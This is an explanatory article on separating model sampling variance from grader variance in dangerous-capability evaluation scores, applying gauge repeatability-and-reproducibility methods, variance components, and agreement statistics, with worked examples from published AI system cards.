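# Separating run-to-run and grader variation in dangerous-capability evaluation scores

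## How a dangerous-capability score is produced and why it varies

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Developers and outside testers run these evaluations on a checkpoint (one saved set of model weights), usually before release. The score can influence which safeguards the model gets, who may use it, and whether the developer releases it. Two tests of the same checkpoint will usually give different scores, partly because the model writes a new answer each time and partly because grading varies. Graders disagree about what score an answer deserves, and one grader may mark the same answer differently on a second reading.

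Engineers who work with gauges and laboratory instruments use measurement systems analysis to split such variation into its sources. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for evaluation statistics, AI evaluators have largely treated scores as exact and published them without error bars. In its re-analysis of a public comparison of language models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on draft guidance, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

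### From prompt to score

An invented, harmless example is an item in which a student has tried to get a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, into *E. coli* bacteria, but four colonies grew where she expected hundreds. The prompt gives her protocol, which has a ten-minute heat shock instead of the usual 45 seconds, and asks what went wrong and what she should try next. An expert has written a rubric of ten criteria, including that the answer should identify the heat shock as too long and should not advise more antibiotic.

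Real tests have the same structure. World Class Bio, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 96 free-response questions, with rubrics that list what an answer must and must not include. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* describes a similar format for a general life-science benchmark, with a scientific prompt, any background material, a free-response answer and a rubric written by experts.

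Evaluation software sends the prompt to the checkpoint, along with settings such as which tools the model may use and how long it may reason. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, normally drawing each token at random from a weighted list of candidates. Each fresh attempt is called a run. One early draw can change the rest of the answer, so a second run may miss the heat shock that the first one caught. Evaluators can turn off the random draws, but small differences in how the serving hardware rounds its arithmetic can still change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied.

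Changes to the evaluation code can also affect scores. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that it updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a SecureBio test of practical virology knowledge, to support newer models' thinking and effort settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 under the old code and 0.55 under the new, while Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider the deviations meaningful for the risk in question. That may well be right, but one pair of scores per model is not enough to separate the effect of the code from run-to-run variation.

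The software saves the run as a transcript, which lets an evaluator change the grader while keeping the answer fixed. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), supports this, and an example in UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* passes one stored log to four grader models in turn.

When graders score different conversations, variation in the model's output gets mixed with variation between graders. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 describes chemistry experts who worked with the model and rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. Two judged it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. But each expert rated a scenario they had developed with the model, so the gap reflects both what the model wrote and who was judging. Having every expert grade every stored conversation would have begun to separate the two.

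A grader turns a transcript into a score, and can be a human expert, a language model with a rubric, or a program. Human experts are slow and expensive, which is the reason RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* gives for automating grading. Any grader will meet borderline answers. For example, the model might tell the student to "check the heat-shock timing" without saying that ten minutes is too long. One grader might award the criterion and another might not, and a language model grading the same answer twice may award it only once.

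Finally the software averages the runs for each item, averages the items, and the evaluator compares the result with a threshold. A repeat could have given another number at five points along the way:

| Source of variation | What the evaluator repeats or changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Item choice | Picks other items of the same kind | Checkpoint, settings, grader |
| Sampling in the model | Makes a new run | Item, settings, grader |
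| Serving conditions | Makes a new run on another machine or day | Item, settings, grader |
| Grader identity | Gives the stored transcript to another grader | Transcript |
| Regrading | Gives the stored transcript to the same grader again | Transcript, grader |

### Variance, repeatability and reproducibility

Suppose the checkpoint answers the plasmid item twice, and graders A and B each mark both transcripts out of ten.

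| | Grader A | Grader B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Run 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Mean | 7 | 5 | 6 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The four marks lie 3, 1, 1 and 3 points from the overall mean of 6, so their variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5. The run means, 8 and 4, each lie 2 points from 6, which gives a variance of 4. The grader means, 7 and 5, each lie 1 point away, which gives 1. And 4 + 1 = 5. Each of those parts is a variance component, the share of the total variance that comes from one source. In this toy case most of the trouble lies in the model's answers, and hiring more graders would not help much. (The split describes these four marks only. Predicting what other runs and other graders would do takes a correction for having seen just two of each.)

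Reproducibility is how closely results agree when a condition changes, which here is the grader. A and B differ by two points on each transcript. Repeatability is how closely results agree when someone repeats the measurement under the same conditions, so it depends on what counts as the measurement. If the measurement is grading a transcript, repeating it means having the same grader regrade that transcript. A might, for example, give run 1 an 8 the second time instead of a 9. If the measurement is the whole procedure, repeating it means doing a new run with the same grader, and A's scores of 9 and 5 show poor repeatability. The table contains no regrades, so it cannot show how consistently A grades the same transcript. A gauge study, in which several operators measure the same objects repeatedly, would provide them.

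The standard error is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of an estimate such as the mean score. It measures how much the mean would typically vary if someone repeated the evaluation. Averaging K independent runs divides the run-to-run variance by K, so four times as many runs halve the run-to-run part of the standard error.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the variance of a single run on a pass/fail item as p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of passing. The variance is 0.25 at a 50% chance, 0.09 at 90%, and zero if the model always or never passes. An average score of 50% therefore doesn't determine how much the score varies between runs. It varies more if the model has a 50% chance of passing every item than if it reliably passes half the items and fails the rest.

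NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) describes a milder version of this contrast in two sets of general reasoning problems, "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies". The tested models averaged roughly 83% on both. On "Penguins in a Table", their results on any one question were more consistent from run to run, but their success varied more from question to question.

### This test, or questions like it

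A score can estimate either how the checkpoint performs on exactly these 96 questions or how it would perform on the wider population of similar questions that the test's authors might have written. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the report behind NIST's announcement, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The best estimate is often the same for both, but the standard errors differ.

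Write n for the number of items and K for the runs per item. Let B be the variance between items in the model's true average score, and W the average run-to-run variance within an item. Then:

- Standard error for the fixed item set = √(W / nK)
- Standard error for the wider population = √(B / n + W / nK)

Suppose a model averages 53% on 96 pass/fail items with ten runs each, and the between-item variance (B) and within-item variance (W) are both about 0.125. The standard error is then 1.1 percentage points for the fixed set of items and 3.8 for the wider population of items. With a hundred runs per item, the first falls to 0.4 points but the second only to 3.6, because more runs on the same items don't measure how the model would do on different ones.

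Treating all 960 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points, which is too large for the fixed set of items and far too small for the wider population. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on a benchmark of cultural values, quotes a warning against this from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Several answers to one item are not independent draws, so the calculation should start from each item's mean. *GYROval* also gives the correction that survey statisticians use, the design effect, 1 + ρ(K − 1), where ρ is the share of the variance that lies between items and K is the number of answers per item. With ρ = 0.5 and K = 10, the design effect is 5.5. The variance for the wider population is therefore 5.5 times what the independence assumption gives, which raises the standard error by a factor of √5.5, from 1.6 to 3.8 points.

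Published dangerous-capability scores do not always make clear whether their stated uncertainty applies to the fixed question set or to questions of that kind in general. SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and reported 52.0% ± 0.3% on the 322 questions of VCT, with at least ten runs. A model gets credit on VCT only for selecting all the correct options, so each answer passes or fails. If the ± is one standard error over ten runs of the fixed set, the run-to-run variance within a question (W) is about 0.03 and the variance between questions (B) is about 0.22. The standard error for virology questions of this kind in general is then about 2.6 points, nearly nine times as large as the reported 0.3. The reported figure is reasonable for judging whether a rerun of VCT would give the same score, but wrong for judging whether the model knows virology at that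 level.

A release decision mostly needs the wider target, since a person with bad intentions will not keep to the test's questions. The fixed set is enough for narrower purposes, such as checking whether a new checkpoint beats an old one on the same items. The wider standard error assumes that the questions are random draws from a population Miller describes as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". This fits dangerous-capability tests poorly, because experts write the items deliberately, often to cover particular bottlenecks. Some tests also have very few items, such as Anthropic's long-form virology evaluation, whose two tasks provide almost no information about B.

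### What a few points can decide

A release threshold is a score that a developer sets to mark a level of concern, and crossing it can affect safeguards or the release itself. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives two thresholds for its long-form virology tasks. A score below 0.50 counts as evidence that the model lacks the capability, a score above 0.80 counts as evidence that it has it, and a score in between means more evaluation is needed. Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 on one task. Anthropic calls it its strongest biology model to date, yet two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored 0.845 and 0.89 on the same task. These are "max of 5" scores, meaning the best of five attempts rather than the average. The best of five increases as scores vary more between attempts, and if scores are normally distributed, it is on average about 1.2 standard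 deviations above the mean.

The same card reports a score just below the threshold on an autonomy evaluation. Anthropic took 45 hard problems from a general software-engineering benchmark and set the threshold at solving more than half of them, averaged over ten trials. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average, against a threshold of 22.5, a gap of 2.8 percentage points. If the trials were independent, the standard error is at most 2.4 points for those 45 problems and between 2.4 and 7.4 points for similar problems in general, depending on how much the problems differ in difficulty. The model therefore probably does fall below half on this set, though by a small margin, but these results don't establish whether it would do so on similar problems in general.

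Anthropic uses these thresholds as reference points, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide based on all the evidence. No single score determined the decision in either case.

### Precision and accuracy

Neither formula above has a term for the grader's leniency. If grader A marks every item one point too high out of ten, the score is ten percentage points too high, but both standard errors stay the same. Standard errors measure precision, which is how closely repeated measurements agree, rather than accuracy, which is how close they come to the truth. The Stanford chapter's example of a precise but inaccurate instrument is a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

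Adding a second grader helps only if the two make different mistakes. Two language models with the same faulty rubric can agree perfectly and both be wrong. RAND researchers who compared five methods of grading with a rubric describe existing model graders as prone to bias and out of line with expert judgement, particularly in specialised scientific fields. A deterministic grading program returns the same verdict every time, even when that verdict is wrong. Anthropic says the automatic scoring in one of its DNA-design tests may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work biologically.

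The model's responses can also make a score consistently wrong. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect by default gives zero to a refusal, an empty answer or an answer in the wrong format, and includes that zero in the average. A model that refuses every item on every run therefore scores 0% with no variance, whatever it knows. SecureBio saw something close to this when Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. To avoid this, Anthropic runs many of its tests on "helpful-only" versions of its models, which are not trained to refuse, though the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed.

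Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, and it can fail even when the model doesn't refuse. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) is an outside assessment of Anthropic's chemical and biological testing. Its reviewers agree with the company's overall conclusion but suspect that an RNA-design test gave the model too few resources. The model had one million tokens, worth about $50, while the reviewers estimate that the human participants had two to ten times the resources. Tooling can matter as much as budget. When Claude Opus 4.6 was tested on speeding up low-level code, its best result was a 190-fold improvement with Anthropic's standard software and a 427-fold improvement with an experimental set-up. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold improvement represents about 40 hours of expert work, so the choice of tooling determined whether the model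 passed that mark.

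## How a gauge study separates repeatability from reproducibility

The plasmid example contained no regrades. A gauge study adds them by having each operator measure every object at least twice. An analysis of variance then splits the differences among the readings into variance components. In a factory, the operators might be inspectors measuring piston rings with a micrometer. In a graded evaluation, the operators are graders, the objects are stored transcripts and the repeat measurements are regrades.

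### Car makers and laboratories

General Motors developed the gauge repeatability and reproducibility (R&R) study in the 1960s, according to *Problems With the AIAG Gauge R&R Study* (Wheeler, 2021). Wheeler is a statistician who has criticised the method for decades. The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) took it over in 1989 and published a reference manual the next year. The customary pass marks come from the manual's fourth edition, *Measurement Systems Analysis* (AIAG, 2010).

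ISO 5725 is a parallel standard for laboratories, in which several of them each measure the same thing a few times. Takeshita, Morita and Suzuki (2026), in *Bootstrap-based estimation and inference for measurement precision under ISO 5725*, set out its basic model, in which a reading is a general mean plus a deviation for the laboratory plus a residual for the individual measurement. They also point out that ISO 5725 and gauge studies define reproducibility differently. The ISO reproducibility variance is the between-laboratory variance plus the repeatability variance, while a gauge study leaves repeatability out. If graders differ from each other with a variance of 25 and each grader's own regrades vary with a variance of 4, the ISO figure for reproducibility is 29 and the gauge figure is 25. If the two variances were swapped, the ISO figure would still be 29, but the gauge figure would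 be 4.

A gauge study can vary a condition other than the person taking the measurements. In an example from JMP's *Measurement Systems Analysis*, a guide from a maker of statistics software, one operator measures one part three times in quick succession, twice a day, on five days. The guide estimates repeatability from the readings made in quick succession, then adds the variation between sessions and between days to get reproducibility in the ISO sense.

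### Sixty marks

In a crossed design, every operator measures every part. According to *Gage R&R Study (Crossed)*, a white paper from the software company Minitab, the usual recommendation is 10 parts, two or three operators and two or three repeats. In an invented example of that size, three graders each mark ten stored transcripts twice on a scale from 0 to 100, producing sixty marks.

AIAG asks for the readings in random order, from operators who don't know which part they are measuring, because its analyses assume that the readings are independent. A human grader who remembers giving a transcript 70 will tend to give it 70 again. A language-model grader will repeat its score every time if its software caches old verdicts. In both cases the graders look more consistent than they are.

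Sources differ on how to choose the operators, who are the graders in a capability evaluation. JMP's *About the Gauge R&R Method* (2026) tells analysts to select them at random, while AIAG calls for people who normally use the instrument. The standard analysis treats the operators as a sample from a larger pool and estimates how much that pool varies. Wheeler (2011), in a reply to readers in *Problems With Gauge R&R Studies*, objects that the AIAG study just assumes the operators are such a sample. If an evaluator will only ever use the same three graders, there is no larger pool, and knowing how lenient each grader is would be more useful.

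### From mean squares to components

The two-way random-effects model describes each mark as a sum:

score = μ + Tᵢ + Gⱼ + (TG)ᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ

Here μ is the overall mean, Tᵢ is how far transcript i lies above or below it, and Gⱼ is how lenient grader j is. (TG)ᵢⱼ is the interaction, or grader j's particular reaction to transcript i. For example, one grader might be especially generous to answers that explain their reasoning. The term eᵢⱼₖ is whatever makes grading k differ from the same grader's other gradings of the same transcript.

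In the model, the four random terms are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. Their variances, V(T), V(G), V(TG) and V(e), are the variance components. Repeatability is V(e), and reproducibility is V(G) + V(TG), so the interaction counts as disagreement between graders. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives the same model for gauges and notes that the variance between parts is not a gauge component. Here the transcripts are the parts, and they should differ because some answers are better than others.

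Nobody can observe the components directly. Analysis of variance starts from four mean squares, each of which is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent comparisons behind it). Most of the mean squares mix several components:

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 9 | 622 | 6V(T) + 2V(TG) + V(e) |
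| Graders | 2 | 342 | 20V(G) + 2V(TG) + V(e) |
| Interaction | 18 | 22 | 2V(TG) + V(e) |
| Repeats | 30 | 4 | V(e) |

The multipliers count marks. Each transcript gets 6 marks, each grader gives 20, and each pairing of a transcript with a grader has 2. With t transcripts, g graders and r gradings they become gr, tr and r, and the degrees of freedom become t − 1, g − 1, (t − 1)(g − 1) and tg(r − 1). *A statistical note on extending Christensen's limits of agreement with the mean* (2025) gives the general table and the estimators that follow from it. Subtracting one row from another isolates each component:

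- V(e) = MS(repeats) = 4
- V(TG) = [MS(interaction) − MS(repeats)] / r = (22 − 4) / 2 = 9
- V(G) = [MS(graders) − MS(interaction)] / tr = (342 − 22) / 20 = 16
- V(T) = [MS(transcripts) − MS(interaction)] / gr = (622 − 22) / 6 = 100

The grader line shows why the subtraction is necessary. Dividing 342 by 20 gives 17.1, the variance of the three graders' average marks. Averages of about 55.9, 60.0 and 64.1 would produce it. But even three equally lenient graders would have slightly different averages, because of chance variation in the interaction and the repeats. That variation contributes 22 / 20 = 1.1 to the variance, which leaves 16 for real differences in leniency.

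The repeatability variance is 4, a standard deviation of 2 points. The reproducibility variance is 16 + 9 = 25, a standard deviation of 5 points. Together they give a measurement variance of 29, or a standard deviation of about 5.4 points for any single mark. These graders are fairly consistent with themselves but much less so with each other, so having each grader mark everything a third time would do little to reduce the measurement variance.

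Leniency and interaction also need different fixes. An evaluator can correct for leniency (the 16) by using the same graders for every model being compared, or by adjusting each grader's marks up or down. Adjusting marks this way doesn't remove the interaction (the 9), because the interaction changes from transcript to transcript. Averaging over more graders would reduce it, and a clearer rubric might too.

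### When an estimate comes out negative

The estimate of V(G) can be negative, even though a true variance cannot, because the formula subtracts one mean square from another. If the graders' mean square had been 12 instead of 342, the formula would give V(G) = (12 − 22) / 20 = −0.5. The three graders' averages would then be closer together than expected from the interaction and the repeats alone.

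Software handles negative component estimates in different ways. Minitab reports them as zero, according to its *Methods and formulas for gage R&R table in Crossed Gage R&R Study*. Restricted maximum likelihood, another estimation method, never produces a negative value because it considers only values of zero and above. SigmaZone's *Variance components*, a help page for another program, describes a footnote identifying which kind of zero the output contains.

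Jiang and Yang write that replacing a negative estimate with zero, deleting the term or using a constrained estimator each changes the procedure, and that the analyst must report the choice. The write-up should also include the original −0.5, because rounding every negative estimate up to zero makes the average across many studies too high. With only three graders in the study, an estimate of zero is weak evidence that graders in general agree. A negative estimate can also result from a mistake in the data. For example, if someone had rescaled each grader's marks to the same average before the analysis, the graders' mean square would be 0 and the estimate −1.1.

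Deleting the interaction term can do more harm. The analysis then pools the interaction's 18 degrees of freedom with the 30 for repeats, and in the ten-transcript case the repeatability variance becomes (18 × 22 + 30 × 4) / 48 = 10.75 instead of 4. Disagreements between graders about particular transcripts would be counted as inconsistency within each grader.

### How much sixty marks can establish

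The estimate of repeatability variance has 30 degrees of freedom. Jiang and Yang's exact formula gives it a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 7.1, or a standard deviation of 1.6 to 2.7 points, which is precise enough for most purposes. The estimate of leniency variance, V(G), has only two degrees of freedom. A similar calculation, which treats the interaction mean square as exact, gives a range of about 3.5 to 670, or a standard deviation of about 2 to 26 points. The study therefore provides almost no information about how much graders in general differ.

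Ten transcripts are also too few to estimate reliably how much transcripts vary. Minitab's statisticians simulated 5,000 studies at each of several settings, and in 95% of the simulations with ten parts, the estimated standard deviation between parts was between 55% and 145% of the true value. An analyst needs about 35 parts to get within 20% of the true value with 90% confidence, and about 135 to get within 10%. The usual indices divide by the variation between parts, so errors in that estimate affect them too.

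### The usual indices and their limits

The two common percentages compare measurement error with the total variation in the marks. One is the ratio of their variances, and the other, which quality engineers call the percentage of study variation, is the ratio of their standard deviations.

| | Variance | Share of total variance | Standard deviation | Share of study variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
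| Repeatability | 4 | 3.1% | 2.0 | 17.6% |
| Reproducibility | 25 | 19.4% | 5.0 | 44.0% |
| All measurement error | 29 | 22.5% | 5.4 | 47.4% |
| Transcripts | 100 | 77.5% | 10.0 | 88.0% |
| Total | 129 | 100% | 11.4 | 100% |

Measurement error accounts for 22.5% of the variance and 47% of the study variation. Both figures describe the same marks, but study variation is measured in standard deviations, so its share is the square root of the variance share (0.474 squared is 0.225). The variance shares for transcripts and measurement error add up to 100%, but their shares of study variation add up to 135% because standard deviations don't add.

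A third index, the number of distinct categories, is 1.41 times the ratio of the two standard deviations, which here is 1.41 × 10 / 5.4 = 2.6. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for number of distinct categories* describes it as the number of groups the measurement system can tell apart. Minitab drops the fraction, which gives 2. A single mark from one of these graders can therefore separate strong transcripts from weak ones, but it hardly supports a middle grade.

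AIAG generally considers a measurement system acceptable if it accounts for less than 10% of study variation, possibly acceptable between 10% and 30%, and unacceptable above 30%. It also requires at least five distinct categories. The three graders fail both criteria. Minitab's *Is my measurement system acceptable?* gives the corresponding limits on the variance scale as 1% and 9%, and the graders' 22.5% is above both. Comparing the 22.5% with the 10% and 30% limits by mistake would make the grading look marginal.

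These tests all depend on the same ratio of transcript variance to measurement variance, so failing all of them does not provide several independent pieces of evidence against the measurement. For instance, the five-category minimum corresponds to about 27% of study variation, which makes it slightly stricter than the 30% limit.

### Are the limits arbitrary?

*Five Common Mistakes with Gage R&R Studies*, by the software vendor SPC for Excel, lists "Using Arbitrary Guidelines" as one of the five. AIAG itself warns in its manual that using its limits as the only criterion "is NOT an acceptable practice", because a supplier can get a better percentage by leaving out real sources of variation or by bringing parts from outside the normal range.

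Choosing more varied transcripts can also improve the result. If the variance among the ten transcripts had been 300 instead of 100, the same graders with the same errors would have scored 29.7%, just inside the middle band. But no choice of transcripts could get them under 10%, because that would require a standard deviation of about 54 points, which is more than is possible for scores between 0 and 100.

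Other critics object to the arithmetic. *Improved Gage R&R Measurement Studies* finds two errors in the AIAG study and considers the final ratios the more serious one. The smaller error is failing to correct the part variation for measurement noise, which in the ten-transcript case would give 622 / 6 = 103.7 instead of 100. Wheeler says he presented most of his criticisms to AIAG in 1992, and that the group gave him an award but changed very little. He calls the estimate of part variation "soft" because it has nine or fewer degrees of freedom, which makes every ratio built on it uncertain. Across the range of true between-transcript standard deviations that Minitab's simulations allow, the 47% could be anything from 28% to 62%, even with the measurement variance held at 29.

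Wheeler's alternative, which SAS software offers as an "Honest Gauge R&R Study", reports shares of variance and sorts measurement systems into four classes by their intraclass correlation, the share of variance due to differences between the parts. For the ten transcripts this is 100 / 129 = 0.775, near the top of his second class (0.50 to 0.80). Second-class systems usually detect a large shift in a process quickly. Wheeler's method therefore rates the grading as decent, although AIAG's limits make it unacceptable based on the same sixty marks. Minitab attributes the disagreement to different purposes, since AIAG's limits come from an industry with tight tolerances, while Wheeler's classes come from people who monitor a process for changes in its average. Neither purpose closely matches deciding whether a model's score has crossed a threshold.

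The 10% and 30% limits are nevertheless used well beyond car parts. *An assessment of skill erosion on high-dose rate brachytherapy treatment planning* (2025) applies them to people who plan radiotherapy. *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* (2024) uses a crossed study to test a language model, with patient vignettes as the parts and prompts as the operators.

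Reporting results in points avoids much of this argument. The statistical note on Christensen's method gives limits of agreement with the mean. By these limits, calculated from the sixty marks, about 95% of marks should lie within 8.8 points of the average of all six marks for their transcript (reproducibility) and within 2.8 points of the same grader's average for that transcript (repeatability). Neither limit depends on how much the transcripts differ.

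None of these figures include errors that stay constant during the study, such as a faulty rubric that all three graders share. Doiron writes in *Dimensional Measurement Uncertainty from Data. Part 2*, published by NIST, that a standard gauge study "does not produce anything like the actual uncertainty".

### Measurement error against a tolerance

One reader of Wheeler's 2011 column defended AIAG on the ground that Wheeler has no way to judge a gauge against a specification. The precision-to-tolerance ratio does this. It divides the spread of the measurement error by the width of the range that the specification allows:

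precision-to-tolerance = k × measurement standard deviation / (upper limit − lower limit)

In an example from JMP's guide, a part may deviate by up to 5 units either way, and the repeatability standard deviation is 0.47. The tolerance is therefore 10 units wide, and with k = 6 the ratio is 6 × 0.47 / 10 = 0.28. Six standard deviations cover 99.73% of a normal distribution. Older studies often used 5.15, which covers 99%, and AIAG insists that anyone who departs from its convention say so clearly.

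A capability threshold usually sets only one limit. With one limit, Minitab divides half the spread by the distance between that limit and the average of all the measurements. If the sixty marks average 60 and the limit is 80, the ratio is 3 × 5.4 / 20 = 81%, or 69% with the older multiplier. Choosing more varied transcripts doesn't lower the ratio unless it changes their average mark. The ratio applies to single marks, and an average over many transcripts and graders varies less.

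Even this ratio doesn't give the chance of a wrong decision. Jiang and Yang pass on advice from the statisticians Woodall and Borror to examine the risk of misclassification as well. In the ten-transcript case, if a large pool of graders would give a transcript an average of 75, one mark from one grader will reach 80 about 18% of the time. For a transcript that would average 70, the chance is about 3%. An evaluator can weigh these probabilities against the harm from a mistake, which is hard to do with "47% of study variation".

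### Destructive tests and nested designs

When a measurement destroys the object, as when an inspector pulls a weld apart, two inspectors cannot measure the same object, so a crossed design is impossible. The usual substitute is a nested design, in which each inspector gets their own batches and tests several pieces from each. This design assumes that the pieces in a batch are practically identical, so any real difference between them counts as poor repeatability. The interaction between inspector and batch also cannot be separated from the differences between batches, because no batch goes to two inspectors.

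Grading leaves a transcript intact, so graders can use the crossed design, and they lose a lot if they don't. Suppose each of the three graders had marked ten transcripts of their own, twice each. Luck in who got the better transcripts would make the averages of two equally lenient graders differ with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. When they mark the same ten transcripts, the figure is 1.5. Anthropic's chemistry experts, who each rated only their own scenario, were in an extreme version of the nested position. (Whether a fresh run by the model counts as a repeat is a harder question, since the model writes a new answer each time.)

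### Pass/fail judgements

When graders only say pass or fail, the model above can't be applied in its usual form because there is no numerical scale. Engineers then use an attribute study, in which several appraisers still judge the same objects more than once. The analysis counts how often appraisers repeat their own verdicts and how often they agree with each other. If the organiser has a trusted verdict for each object, the analysis also shows how often each appraiser wrongly passes or fails one.

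AIAG's methods for such data include kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two graders judge 100 transcripts. Both pass 40, both fail 40, and they disagree on the other 20, with each grader passing 10 of those. They agree on 80%. Each passes half of the transcripts, so they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Now suppose passes are rare, as is common when a test is hard for the model. Both graders pass 5, both fail 85, and they disagree on the other 10, with each passing 5 of those. Agreement rises to 90%, but chance agreement rises to 82%, so kappa falls to 0.44. Reporting only percent agreement would make the graders look more consistent in the second case, although they agree on just 5 of the 15 transcripts that either of them passed.

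The choice of objects matters here as much as it does for the percentages of study variation. Graders will agree perfectly on a set of obvious passes and failures. AIAG's signal-detection approach sorts the objects by reference value and looks for the band where appraisers give mixed verdicts. A wider band means more measurement error. A study needs borderline transcripts to locate that band.

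## Whether the method fits a model checkpoint

In the study with sixty marks, the parts were stored transcripts. A release decision is about the checkpoint, though, and an evaluator can treat the checkpoint as the part instead:

| Role in the factory | Transcript as the part | Checkpoint as the part |
|---|---|---|
| Part | One stored answer | One saved set of weights |
| Operator | Grader | Grader |
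| Instrument | Rubric and grading instructions | Items, evaluation software, serving hardware and rubric |
| Repeat | Regrade of the same transcript | New run on the same item |

Existing studies differ in what they measure. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, adapt gauge analysis to panels of language-model judges. The objects they measure are single items, each with two candidate answers. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measures the AI system instead, arguing that a study of items tests the quality of the labelling rather than of the benchmark. A dangerous-capability evaluation needs both a study of transcripts, to check whether the graders grade well, and a study of the checkpoint, to determine how far to trust the final score.

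### A new run and a regrade

When an inspector measures the same piston ring twice, any difference between the readings comes from the measuring. Regrading an answer is the exact equivalent, because the grader reads the same text twice. A new run is more like measuring another ring from the factory, since the new answer may really be better or worse than the last one.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two language-model judges scored the same answers 50 times. Grading noise made up 23% of the variance in scores for one judge and 42% for the other. *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, ran its judge two more times on 30 tasks, and each system's overall score varied with a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.6 points. The results differ partly because averaging over 30 tasks cancels much of the noise in individual scores. Both studies regraded existing answers, so neither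 measures how much the scores would change if the systems did the tasks again. Those changes can be large, since Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus report in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores on a coding benchmark differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run is used.

Some published "repeats" fit neither meaning. In *InfiCoEvalChain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report an average standard deviation of 1.67 points over ten runs of each model on HumanEval, a general coding benchmark, but they varied the inference settings slightly between runs. Their figure therefore includes variation from both the model's random sampling and the changed settings, and a rerun with fixed settings might well show less spread.

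### The score model

When the checkpoint is the thing being measured, the transcript term from the gauge model splits in two, because an answer can score badly on a hard item or through an unlucky run. For one checkpoint the model becomes:

score = mean + item + run within item + grader + item-by-grader + remainder

or, in symbols,

score = μ + Iᵢ + Rᵢₖ + Gⱼ + (IG)ᵢⱼ + eᵢₖⱼ

μ is the checkpoint's average score over all items, runs and graders, and Iᵢ is how much better or worse it does on item i. Rᵢₖ is how much better or worse its answer in run k is than its usual answer to that item. Gⱼ is grader j's leniency, as before, and (IG)ᵢⱼ is now that grader's extra leniency or harshness on an item rather than on a transcript. The remainder combines a grader's extra leniency or harshness on one specific answer (the run-by-grader interaction) with regrade noise.

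According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers at Princeton University, NIST's draft guidance covers two of these sources, the sampling of answers and the sampling of items. The grader terms are added to these two whenever graders can differ.

Anand's model has extra terms because it covers many systems at once. With a single checkpoint, those terms merge into the ones above. In particular, no amount of data from one checkpoint can separate a grader's general leniency from a special liking for that checkpoint's style.

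What an evaluator can separate depends on the design. Suppose the ten transcripts in the sixty-mark study came from ten different items, one run each. The study put the variance between transcripts at 100, between graders at 16, in the interaction at 9 and between repeats at 4. Suppose also that the 100 is really 70 for items and 30 for runs, and that the 9 is really 7 for item-by-grader and 2 for run-by-grader. Different designs would then give these results on average:

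| Design | Variances the evaluator can estimate | What stays mixed or hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Several runs, several graders, one grading each | Item 70, run 30, grader 16, item-by-grader 7, remainder 6 | Run-by-grader and regrade noise, inside the remainder |
| One run, several graders, two gradings each | Transcript 100, grader 16, interaction 9, regrade noise 4 | Hard items and unlucky runs |
| Several runs, one grader, one grading each | Between items 77, between runs 36 | Item difficulty with the grader's tastes, run variation with grading noise; leniency is hidden |
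| One run, one grader, one grading each | A single total of 113 | Everything except leniency, which is hidden |

Many published scores come from the fourth design. Anand points out that an evaluator with a single replicate cannot compute the test's noise. A test that SecureBio runs ten times is in the third row if one grader marks every answer. Its run-to-run spread already includes regrade noise, which makes it easy to calculate a standard error but doesn't help in deciding whether to improve the grading. In both one-grader designs, the 16 for leniency does not appear in the data, although it still affects the score.

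### One checkpoint has no spread

The gauge percentages divide by the variation between parts, and a single checkpoint provides no such variation. An evaluator could use the variation among other models instead, but the result would then depend on which models are included. Anand tested 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt configurations each, on general benchmarks. When the panel included only ten current frontier models, the share of variance due to differences between systems fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of the four sets of items. Any percentage based on that share would make the graders look worse, even though they were no worse.

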